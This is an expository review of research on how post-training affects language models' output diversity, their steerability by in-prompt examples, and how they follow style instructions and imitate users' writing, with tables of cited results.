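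Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't have to narrow a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four instruct models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started out too uniform, but with enough examples, all four came close to the human level of variety. A narrow result after SFT may therefore reflect narrow examples. If a model's default voice comes from two teachers' prose, a slight majority preference among raters isn't needed to explain it.

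These measurements mostly concern what a model says, and its wording can change differently. On a story-writing task, the variety of meaning in Think's outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20 over training, while a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Quality also improved. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while RL-Zero, which kept nearly all of the base model's variety, won about half of its comparisons.

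### The reward depends on the prompt

This explains how a model could come to write nearly every email politely when the prompt doesn't mention style, but not why it would stay polite after the user asks for something terse. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x, which includes the user's request. If raters see "short, dry, no greeting" in the prompt and prefer the reply that complies, then by the same mathematics, a 60% preference for terse replies to that prompt produces terse replies 98% of the time. Replies to any one request would vary little in style, but the model's voice would still change from one request to another.

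The default wins only if a further condition holds. The table shows how often the model would write a terse email when the prompt asks for one, with β = 0.1. In the last column, the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write a polite email as a terse one despite the request, as in the earlier example of Bayesian reasoning.

| Raters who prefer the terse reply | Terse replies, even start | Terse replies, 1,000-to-1 start |
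|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | almost none |
| 60% | 98% | 5% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 83% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A model could keep its default style when users ask for another because most raters prefer polished replies to ones that follow the request, or because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the default so likely that a modest preference for compliance can't overcome it. The default could also persist if few training prompts asked for a particular style. Rewarding terse replies would then have little effect on training, and the model would have to generalize from prompts where raters preferred polish.

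There is only indirect evidence on how common style requests are. Olmo 3's post-training stories range from fan fiction to toilet humor, but Hamilton and Mimno sorted them by source and topic, not by the style the prompt asked for. Fewer than a tenth of the stories came from the DPO data, so preference training may have included little creative writing of any style. Requests to match pasted samples are also harder to judge, because a rater has to read the samples first, and someone paid per item has little reason to do that carefully.

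The evidence on whether reward models favor polish regardless of the request is mixed. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the question from a reasoning problem generally changed the reward less than deleting parts of the solution did. A reward model whose scores barely depend on the question might also be insensitive to a style instruction, but the experiment didn't test style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers evidence against such a bias. Its pairs of responses differ in whether they meet a particular user's criteria, and classifiers given only stylistic features identified the better response at most 65% of the time. Reward models' preferences also persisted after paraphrasing, so the models were not relying mainly on surface style. But these results don't show that the models would choose a blunt reply over a polished one when the user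 had asked for bluntness.

Two results support the objection more directly. Skobelev and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues (2024) found less diversity after RLHF in summarization but no meaningful difference in instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues tested a version of RL-Zero rewarded only for following instructions, and it kept 99% of the base model's diversity. Rewarding instruction following evidently doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs, though the RL-Zero models were also much worse at following instructions than the fully trained Think model.

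The best evidence that a style can spread beyond the prompts on which it was rewarded is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It applied the reward only when the prompt called for that personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks later training may have reinforced the habit by reusing the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

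The model had still learned to distinguish the two situations. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit had also spread from a requested style into the default, which is the opposite of the problem facing the user with the terse emails.

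## Whether post-trained models adapt less to examples in the prompt

A model's strong preference for polite emails does little harm if the model drops it after seeing three terse examples in the prompt. Sorensen and colleagues tested this ability to adapt to new information in the prompt, which they call in-context steerability. Instruct models often predicted people's answers and texts from examples less well than base models did. But few of the tasks concern style, and much of the gap comes from instruct models' overconfidence, which is not the same as ignoring the examples.

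### How a confident prior resists evidence

When the examples in a prompt only bring out a skill the model already has, the model can do well by giving nearly all the probability to one answer. But if the examples are a stranger's emails, the model has to allow for many possible writers and narrow them down as it reads more emails.

How fast a model narrows down the possible writers of the samples in its prompt depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Suppose two models open 90% of their emails with a greeting when the prompt contains no samples. Model A's prior is that most people always use a greeting and a few never do, so a single email reveals a lot about its writer. Model B's prior is that everyone uses a greeting about nine times in ten, so an email without one looks like chance.

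In a standard statistical model, the strength of a prior is equivalent to a number of emails already seen. Let it be one email for Model A and 100 for Model B. After n samples without a greeting, the probability that the next email has one is 0.9/(1 + n) for A and 90/(100 + n) for B:

| Samples without a greeting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 45% | 89% |
| 3 | 23% | 87% |
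| 10 | 8% | 82% |
| 80 | 1% | 50% |

Both models have the same default and update correctly on the same evidence, but only Model B would keep greeting the user's colleagues. A test without samples in the prompt would not reveal this difference.

### Predicting people from examples

Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, to measure steerability. In many tasks, the model predicts one person's responses. In one, the prompt contains up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, and the model predicts the next answer. Other tasks involve interchangeable texts, such as haikus, or random draws, such as flips of a biased coin.

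The researchers compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each base model with one prompt format and each instruct model with three, keeping the instruct model's best result. An unfamiliar format is therefore unlikely to explain an instruct model's poor score.

For multiple-choice tasks, they measured accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's top answer was correct. For all tasks, they also measured loss:

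loss = −log p(yₖ | z, y₀, …, yₖ₋₁)

Here z is the description of the task, y₀ to yₖ₋₁ are the examples so far, and yₖ is the actual next output. The loss is low when the model gave that output a high probability. The table counts statistically significant differences, with one comparison for each task and model family:

| Measure | Comparisons | Instruct worse | No clear difference | Instruct better |
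|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free text, Spectrum Suite | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy, ordinary capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

In each of the two accuracy rows, the published counts add up to one less than the total. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train instruct models on.

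Instruct models did at least as well on nearly all the capability tasks, which included science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, so a general decline in ability can't explain the other results. But a model can answer a science question correctly while ignoring the examples before it, so these results don't show that instruct models still make full use of examples whenever a task has one right answer.

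Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: very strong priors, too much training on tasks with a single correct answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. They compared finished models, so they can't tell which of these causes apply.

### Overconfidence can look like a failure to adapt

The loss results are more lopsided than the accuracy results, and the World Values Survey task shows why. Gemma's base and instruct models had similar accuracy (42.1% and 40.4%), but the instruct model's loss was much higher (4.10 versus 1.50) because it gave far too much probability to its wrong answers. The geometric average of the probability given to the person's actual answer was 22% for the base model and 1.7% for the instruct model.

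The same pattern holds across the multiple-choice tasks reserved for testing. On average, the instruct models' loss was more than twice the base models', but their accuracy was only about 1% lower in relative terms.

A model that has moved further toward the user's style can even have a higher loss. Suppose a user leaves out the greeting in 80% of their emails. A model that predicts no greeting with 80% probability has an expected loss of 0.50. A model that predicts no greeting with 99.9% probability has an expected loss of 1.38, although it has moved further from the polite default. The second model is still the better choice for a user who wants one email without a greeting.

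Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because making a model more confident in its top answer leaves the answer unchanged. The 35 significant drops in accuracy are therefore better evidence of weaker steerability than the larger number of losses. But the reported averages combine predictions made after different numbers of examples, so they measure how well a model predicts with examples, not how much each additional example helps. An instruct model would also score worse if its initial predictions matched the person less well but it learned just as much from each example.

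The effect also varied by model family. On the multiple-choice tasks, the instruct version had higher loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, its loss was higher in 11 comparisons, about the same in 11 and lower in 3.

### Always giving the likeliest answer

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied overconfidence in a simpler setting. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. GPT-4o responded to the prompt, but it gave the more likely answer instead of varying its answers in the requested proportions.

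The error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual proportions. Always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives a distance of 0.3. On five such targets, the base versions of three models averaged about 0.2. The instruct versions were further from the targets than the base versions, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B.

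Post-training increased the distance at every stage of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family:

| Stage | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| RLVR | 0.442 |

Each stage builds on the one before, so the table shows where the error accumulated, not what DPO or RLVR would do alone. The prompts also differed, with three worked examples for the base models and none for the instruct models.

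Jang and colleagues removed that difference in a further experiment by using the three-example prompt throughout. They calculated how post-training had changed each weight, then added different fractions of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. For the step from OLMo 2's base model to its SFT version, the distances were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410. The difference in prompts therefore accounts for some of Qwen's original gap but almost none of OLMo's.

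Not all additional training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received trillions of additional tokens of pretraining but no instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary base model's.

Examples barely helped GPT-4o. When the prompt included 20 answers in the right proportions, the model's average distance from those proportions fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. But when Jang and colleagues asked for 20 answers in a single reply, the distance was 0.03, so the model could represent the proportions even though it did not reproduce them when answering one at a time.

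Suppose a user leaves out the greeting in 70% of emails, and a model always picks the most likely option. A single email without a greeting is a good imitation, but over a hundred emails the model would leave it out every time, and the user's less frequent habits would disappear. The failure matters more when the sample emails shift the probabilities without making the user's style the most likely option. Model B in the earlier example still has an 87% chance of including a greeting after three emails, so if it always picked the most likely option, it would include one every time.

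### Training that weakens or preserves steerability

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately made models less steerable. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where one answer fits a value such as individual autonomy and the other fits its opposite. They trained models to choose one side, then tested whether the models would choose the other when told to.

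SFT moved the models' default almost entirely to the trained side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, the models also became steadily worse at following instructions to take the opposing side. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects. The models' ability to follow these instructions also declined on topics that weren't in the training questions, and eventually in answers they wrote in their own words.

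A model's steerability could also change largely independently of its default. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had become almost impossible to steer and briefly trained them to recognize which answer matched each value. Steerability rose to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed the same.

This is good evidence that one-sided training can make models less steerable, but the training was far more one-sided than any normal recipe. It also concerned values and explicit instructions, not writing samples.

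How much a post-trained model relies on its prompt seems to depend heavily on what its training data required. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that SFT can reduce a model's reliance on the prompt's contents. They attribute this to training examples that the model can answer without those contents, which come to dominate the updates. The 2025 paper's own model, trained on tasks that required it to stick to a supplied list of claims, continued to rely on the prompt, and DPO strengthened that reliance.

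Spectrum Tuning, the training method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, also makes the model practice using the prompt. It starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Choose a task and put its description at the start of a sequence.
2. Add examples of the task's outputs in random order, with any inputs they need.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and update the weights only on the outputs.
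4. Leave out the description 20% of the time, so that the model has to work out the task from the examples.

The model does best if it spreads its probability over all the plausible outputs when it has only a description, then uses the examples to narrow that range for later outputs in the same sequence.

The researchers tested Spectrum Tuning on tasks from sources kept out of training. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was about the same in 10 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. On free text, their loss was about the same in 28 of 33 comparisons, better in 4 and worse in 1. Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly preserves a base model's steerability and improves its calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match how often it is right.

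When the researchers started from instruct models instead, the average loss on free text was 5% higher than with the standard method. For ordinary instruct models it was 30% higher, so the further training reversed most of the increase from instruction tuning. The researchers also trained base models on a small set of ordinary capability tasks in the same format, and these models were nearly as steerable as those trained on an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. Training on tasks with one correct answer evidently doesn't have to make a model less steerable, at least in small amounts and with several examples in each sequence.

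The tuned models are not a ready replacement for an assistant. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the tuned version of Gemma scored 41%, compared with 81% for the instruct version. It might make better use of the user's three emails but fail to mention Thursday even when asked to.

### Adapting to a conversation partner

Most of Spectrum Suite concerns opinions, ratings and numbers, and even its free-text tasks mix style with content. To predict what a particular British participant will write about a policy, a model has to predict the person's opinion as well as their wording, and an error in either raises the loss. The score also depends on the probability the model assigns to the person's exact text, so a model could score badly and still write something that sounds like them.

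Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) measured style more directly in *Do language models accommodate their users?*. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's habits, such as how often they use pronouns or how long they speak, which linguists call convergence. The researchers tested for it in 16 models, the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 at four sizes each.

The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues written for English learners, and from film scripts and NPR radio interviews. After at least five turns, the model took over one speaker's part. Blevins and colleagues compared the other speaker's previous turn with the model's reply, the original human reply, and a random line from the same collection.

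For function words, they used this score:

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the rates of one class of words in the two turns. If articles make up 10% of one turn and 5% of the other, the match is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. The table shows the average over nine classes in DailyDialog, along with two measures of repeated vocabulary:

| Source of the reply | Function-word match | Words not in the previous turn | Overlap in proper nouns |
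|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 0.538 | 75.7% | 1.5% |
| Random line | 0.505 | 78.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.571 | 67.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 0.528 | 73.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.566 | 68.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruct | 0.493 | 76.1% | 6.7% |

The base models matched the partner's function words more closely than the original speaker did and reused more of the partner's vocabulary. The instruct models did both less. For Llama, this brought the replies closer to human behavior. But the instruct models repeated proper nouns far more than people did.

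Gemma's instruct version erred in the opposite direction, matching its partner's function words less well than a random line did. Part of the reason is its habit of adding conjunctions. It used more of them than the original speaker in 47% of its replies. In one example, a shop assistant points out the shelf with the medicine. The base model answers "Thank you", while the instruct model says "Great" and begins its next sentence with "And". This looks more like a default voice persisting despite the context than anything in the survey or coin-flip tasks. But it depends on the kind of conversation. In the radio interviews, Gemma's base and instruct versions matched function words almost equally well.

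A model can match its partner closely without adapting. Most turns contain no quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many"), so a model that rarely uses them will match most partners by accident. The largest Llama base model underused quantifiers at similar rates whether or not the partner had just used one. So some of the base models' apparent flexibility also comes from habit.

The user with the three emails wants the model to match samples of their own writing. In these dialogues, that corresponds to matching the earlier turns of the speaker whom the model replaces, rather than the partner's. Blevins and colleagues compared the model's first reply with every earlier turn. On most measures, similarity followed the same pattern as in human replies, which resemble the speaker's own earlier turns more than the partner's. Both base and instruct models seem to distinguish between the two speakers'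 styles, at least in short exchanges.

The study shows that post-training can reduce stylistic adaptation, and that the base model is not always the right standard. However, the models weren't asked to match a style. Replies were also limited to 40 tokens, and the conversations were scripted or formal, so the study can't show whether a voice would last through a whole email.

### When a weaker response is an improvement

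Instruct models also tend to resist other material in the prompt, sometimes for good reason. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tested how models respond to a false statement in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Instruct models in three families rejected a brief, unsupported statement much more often than their base models did. When a coherent passage gave evidence for the same falsehood, the difference nearly disappeared, and both kinds of model accepted the falsehood at least 88% of the time.

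This is what we would expect from a strong prior that evidence can still shift. It suggests that an instruct model might adapt better to several long samples of a user's writing than to three short ones, though the experiment tested facts rather than style.

Post-trained models often adapt less to the prompt than their base models do, but not always. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), most base models accepted contradictory statements at least as readily as their instruct versions, but the instruct version of Qwen3 8B accepted them 18% more often than its base model. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that added context lowered base models' performance on a factual test by 13.5% to 31.9%, and instruct models' performance by 4.5% to 15.3%.

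Developers have good reason to train models to resist false claims and distractions, because this makes them more reliable. The same caution is less useful with writing samples. Three emails may be too few to show all of a user's habits, but they are accurate examples of how that user has written.

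## Following explicit instructions about style

If three sample emails don't change a model's voice, the user can describe the style they want. They might write "no em dashes" or "keep sentences under twelve words", or ask for an email that is "dry, warm, a little impatient". Post-training makes models much better at following such instructions, but a model can follow them fully and still write in its default voice.

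### Constraints and descriptions

A short program can check whether a reply follows the instruction "no em dashes." The instruction-following test IFEval uses constraints that can be checked this way. Its strictest measure counts a reply as correct only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time would pass about 73% of prompts with three independent constraints.

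No program can reliably decide whether an email is a little impatient, so researchers usually have another language model judge it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluates methods of changing a model's behavior, scores how strongly a reply expresses the requested concept, how relevant it is and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. An email that is exactly as impatient as requested but doesn't mention Thursday would score badly.

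Neither kind of score measures whether the email sounds like the user. Suppose the user asks for dry, warm and a little impatient, and gets this:

> Hi Sam! The draft needs until Thursday, because apparently Section 2 wasn't finished making my week interesting. Thank you so much for bearing with me. I truly appreciate it, and I promise we're nearly there!

The user might have written this:

> thursday, sorry. section 2 again. you'd have hated the old numbers anyway

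A judge could find all three traits in both emails. The description leaves the greeting, punctuation, sentence length and much else open, so the model fills those in from its default while still following the instructions. To get closer to their own style, users would have to describe more, and few people can list their own habits.

Researchers run into the same problem when they turn writing samples into descriptions. STYLL, an earlier method that Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, used as a baseline, has a model summarize samples as a list of words such as "clear, concise, persuasive", then rewrite another text to fit the list. Yang and Carpuat warn that such lists may move a text away from its original style without reproducing the target. They measure the two movements separately, using cosine similarity between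 authorship embeddings:

Away = (1 − cos(rewrite, original)) / 2

Towards = (1 + cos(rewrite, target)) / 2

In an invented example, a polite email has a similarity of 0.3 to the user's writing. The rewritten version has a similarity of 0.2 to the polite email and still 0.3 to the user's writing. Its Away score is 0.4, compared with 0 for an unchanged text, but its Towards score is 0.65, the same as the polite email's. The instruction changed the email a lot but brought it no closer to the user's writing.

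Yang and Carpuat's method has the model analyze the sample using Biber's dimensions before rewriting. In tests on two small Llama instruct models, this method matched or beat the other prompts on style and preserved meaning much better. Describing the style more systematically therefore helps, at least with models of that size.

### The case for post-training

A base model processes a style instruction as text to continue, so it may continue "Write the email in short, dry sentences" with a second piece of writing advice. Developers train instruct models to follow the instruction instead, partly by rewarding replies that meet checkable constraints. On IFEval, a benchmark that tests compliance with such constraints, Gemma's ordinary instruct version scored about twice as high as the version that Sorensen and colleagues trained from the base model.

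Instruct models also respond to a wide range of style descriptions. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, compiled 1,010 style instructions in 26 categories, such as "Use short, punchy words" and "Use all caps for emphasis". They gave three instruct models, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 14B and OLMo 2 13B, one to ten of these instructions at a time and collected 1.8 million answers to 300,000 questions from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Yahoo Answers.

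Kim and Jurgens plotted some of the answers using a style embedding. Answers written under different instructions formed distinct clusters, and similar instructions produced neighboring clusters. Answers written without a style instruction lay near those written under "Use professional language only". Human answers lay near the ones with short, punchy words. The models' default style differed noticeably from how people write on these sites, but the models changed style when instructed to.

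The distinct clusters are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training leaves a model with only one voice, though they don't show that the models followed every part of a ten-feature instruction, and a two-dimensional plot distorts distances. The result also suggests that some failures come from poor descriptions of the style. Kim and Jurgens trained a decoder to turn a text's style embedding into a written instruction. Output from models that followed these instructions was 26.1% closer to the style of human texts than output from baseline methods that prompted a model with the text directly.

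Some requests are easier to obey than others. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports how well nine models produced various qualities when prompted, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Requested quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 |
| Serious | 98.2 |
| German | 96.6 |
| Humorous | 83.9 |
| Informal | 41.5 |

A model that is formal by default can score well on formality without responding to the instruction, so the score of 99.2 is weak evidence that the models follow it. They did far worse on informality, which requires them to move away from the default. This gap is consistent with a pull toward the default, but it isn't conclusive. Two methods that change a model's activations directly also scored poorly on informality, at 48.1 and 15.4, so the scoring may have been unusually strict, or the test questions may have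 been poorly suited to casual answers.

### Changing more than the user asked

A user who asks for a shorter email may get one that is also more formal. Chang and colleagues designed their study of rewriting to catch such side effects, which checking only the length would miss. They took 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, and wrote 32 requests for each. Every request combined changes to three of the four qualities they measured, such as "slightly" more formal and "much" shorter. They included combinations that users seldom ask for, because a model might handle "more formal and longer" but not "more formal but shorter".

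They scaled each quality from 0 to 1 and computed three numbers. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested and actual results. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the sideways movement, as a share of all movement.

Suppose the user wants an email 0.4 shorter on this scale, and the model makes it 0.3 shorter and 0.3 more formal. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

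That example is close to the best result in the study. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, meaning a typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for results chosen at random. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70B version, but side effects remained common at every size.

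Adding instructions such as "don't change anything else" didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest error helped, so the models could produce better rewrites than they usually gave. Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, penalizing steering error. In a simpler test with two qualities, the trained model did about as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, though it still had side effects. Further post-training can therefore make a model follow style instructions more closely.

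When a model told to change one feature of its style also changes another, the cause may be pretraining rather than a pull toward the default voice. Difficult writing tends to be formal in human texts too, so the model could have learned from them to change difficulty and formality together.

Vafa and colleagues tested a harder kind of request, in which people had to find the right description themselves. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. Participants saw the rewritten headline and had five attempts to get the same model to produce it, without using any of the headline's words in their prompts. They generally did poorly, even though the model had already written the headline. Some of the difficulty surely lay in putting a style into words, which is also a problem for a user who asks for "dry, warm, a little impatient".

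Yang and Carpuat, Kim and Jurgens, and Chang and colleagues all tested fully trained instruct models, one reply at a time. Their results can't show whether SFT or preference optimization did more to make models follow style instructions, or whether a model that avoids em dashes in its first reply still avoids them fifty messages later. Dierking and colleagues did measure how instruction-following changed during training, but for instructions about values rather than style.

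### ChatGPT's em dashes

ChatGPT's heavy use of em dashes became one of the best-known signs of AI writing. Many users forbade the dash in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported that ChatGPT ignored this instruction, even though its meaning was clear and compliance was easy to check.

On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Digital Trends that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users' custom instructions tell it not to use em dashes. He called this a "small-but-happy win". OpenAI's own statement was more cautious. According to heise online, in *Sam Altman* (2025), the company confirmed that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding em dashes when custom instructions asked it to. ChatGPT's default use of em dashes did not change.

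The announcement is good evidence that an instruction could suppress the habit after all. Altman gave no compliance rate, which matters because users notice even rare failures. If a model slips in 2% of replies, a user who reads 50 replies has a 64% chance of seeing at least one forbidden dash. Altman also didn't explain the fix. OpenAI might have trained the model further or changed its system prompt, and Milička and colleagues found that a long system prompt alone can shift style substantially.

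The fix for em dashes doesn't show that the rest of the voice became easier to change. A model can replace each dash with a comma or a colon and keep the same sentence rhythm, stock phrases and cheerful closing line. Em dashes are also about the easiest habit to train away, because a program can count them, which it can't do with a trait like impatience. A better test would compare replies with and without the instruction on features the instruction doesn't mention.

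### What OpenAI thinks should happen

Under OpenAI's own rules, a user's requested style should override the model's default. The company's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. Some defaults should be easier to override than others. Truthfulness and objectivity should change only if the user explicitly asks, while tone and style are weaker "guideline-level" defaults that context alone can override. So a user who pastes in three terse emails shouldn't have to ask for terseness.

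The default has also changed. In early 2025, OpenAI described it in the Spec as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". A revision on October 29, 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganized the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, cites the official changelog's explanation that style should depend more on users' preferences.

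In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the hierarchy of rules essentially unchanged, with context still able to override guidelines. Mowshowitz objects to what OpenAI counted as style, since it deleted whole sections on being curious and loving humanity. How readily a model should drop these traits when a user wants a colder voice depends partly on whether they are style or character.

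Mowshowitz also quotes a passage from the new Spec that is close to the email example, about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT may raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. Softening the email without telling the user would presumably break that rule.

All this describes how models are meant to behave. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully match the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI had given several reasons for this in March, including that training can accidentally teach behavior the Spec rules out. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%, though it wasn't specifically about style.

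Developers can also change the default voice without making it easier to override. On the day of the October revision, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for users on ChatGPT's free and Go plans, according to release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. That helps users who disliked the flattery, but those who want a different voice still depend on how well the model follows instructions.

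### Advice that stays reassuring

OpenAI's idea that style should adapt to context without an explicit request is a demanding one. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tested something similar for personal advice, where some situations call for comfort and others for a challenge. Their "personas" are approaches to giving advice, so they involve content as well as style:

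| Persona | Approach |
|---|---|
| Healer | Comforts, and supports the person's own judgment |
| Stoic | Challenges, and helps the person face reality |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical guidance |
| Enabler | Comforts without helping the person think or choose |
| Doomer | Criticizes harshly without offering a way forward |

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro replied to 1,280 situations from Reddit, and another model classified the replies. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's replies were classified as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human replies that Reddit users had favored. The size of the gap varied with other judges, but the models' share was always higher.

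Kumar and colleagues also compared the released stages of Olmo 3 7B. On 1,652 situations, the Healer share was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% for the final instruct model. Most of the shift came with SFT. The base model's choice of persona was more varied, but it agreed with the human reply's only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the greater variety didn't reflect better judgment.

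These figures describe default behavior, since nobody had told the models which approach to take. Kumar and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model follows instructions in a further experiment. They gave the instruct model guidance derived from the human reply, either as scores for how comforting and constructive it was or as a reconstructed line of reasoning, and the model then wrote its own advice. Without guidance, at least one of six attempts was a constructive challenge in 7.9% of the situations that called for one. Guidance roughly tripled the rate, to 21.7% with the scores and 23.1% with the reasoning, in the 77 situations used for the comparison.

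The model could write in the less usual persona and did so more often when guided, but in more than three-quarters of cases none of its six attempts succeeded. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a default that persists despite guidance. But the test was small and covered only one 7B model, and neither form of guidance is much like a user asking for a blunt answer.

Training the model to copy the human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. When the human reply was Stoic, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomer. In a blind study, 178 people with experience giving advice ranked the imitations above the ordinary instruct model's replies only about a quarter of the time. They expected the instruct model's advice to be more welcome at first and more helpful in the long run.

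Separating the approach from the wording worked better. Kumar and colleagues had the instruct model write several replies, some guided by the human answer, and fine-tuned it on those whose persona came closest to the human's. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of the advice. In a second study, 159 raters expected this model's advice to be more helpful in the long run than the original model's, but also more likely to do harm. They liked the two models' advice about equally at first.

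## Imitating a particular person from writing samples

Writing samples can show a model habits that users couldn't describe. Researchers have tested how well models pick up these habits from samples by journalists, office workers, bloggers and reviewers. Samples usually make the output more like the person's writing, but in most of these studies it still falls well short of a match, and the model's own habits stay recognizable.

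### The standard task

Most of the studies use some version of these steps:

1. Choose a text by the author and keep it hidden from the model.
2. Have a language model summarize the hidden text in neutral words.
3. Give the model the summary and a few of the author's other texts, and ask for a new text in the same style.
4. Compare the new text with the author's real writing.

The summary keeps the content fixed, so a change of subject isn't mistaken for a change of style. The last step can compare the new text with either the hidden text or the author's other texts. Because the hidden text has the same content as the new one, the two can look like one person's work even if their styles differ.

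Wang and colleagues gave this task to six models and collected more than 40,000 texts from each. Every prompt contained five writing samples, which averaged between 300 and 600 words each, depending on the genre. The researchers trained neural networks to judge whether two texts had the same author (verification) and to identify who wrote a text (attribution). They also measured how far each imitation was from the author's usual habits and ran the AI detector GPTZero on the results.

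### What samples add

Four of the models also wrote every text from the summary alone, which shows how much the samples contributed. In the table, "verified" is the share of texts that the verification network matched to the right author. "Top five" is the share for which the attribution network ranked the right author among its top five candidates. The ranges cover the four models.

| Genre | Verified, no samples | Verified, five samples | Top five, no samples | Top five, five samples | Top five, real texts |
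|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% | 84–88% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% | 27–29% | 56–62% | 80% |
| Forums | 49–57% | 56–66% | 19% | 26–36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% | 16–20% | 38–44% | 96% |

Even when models had seen none of the sender's writing and so couldn't imitate it, the verification network accepted about 85% of their emails. The network compared each new email with the hidden one, so the content the two shared probably explains much of that figure.

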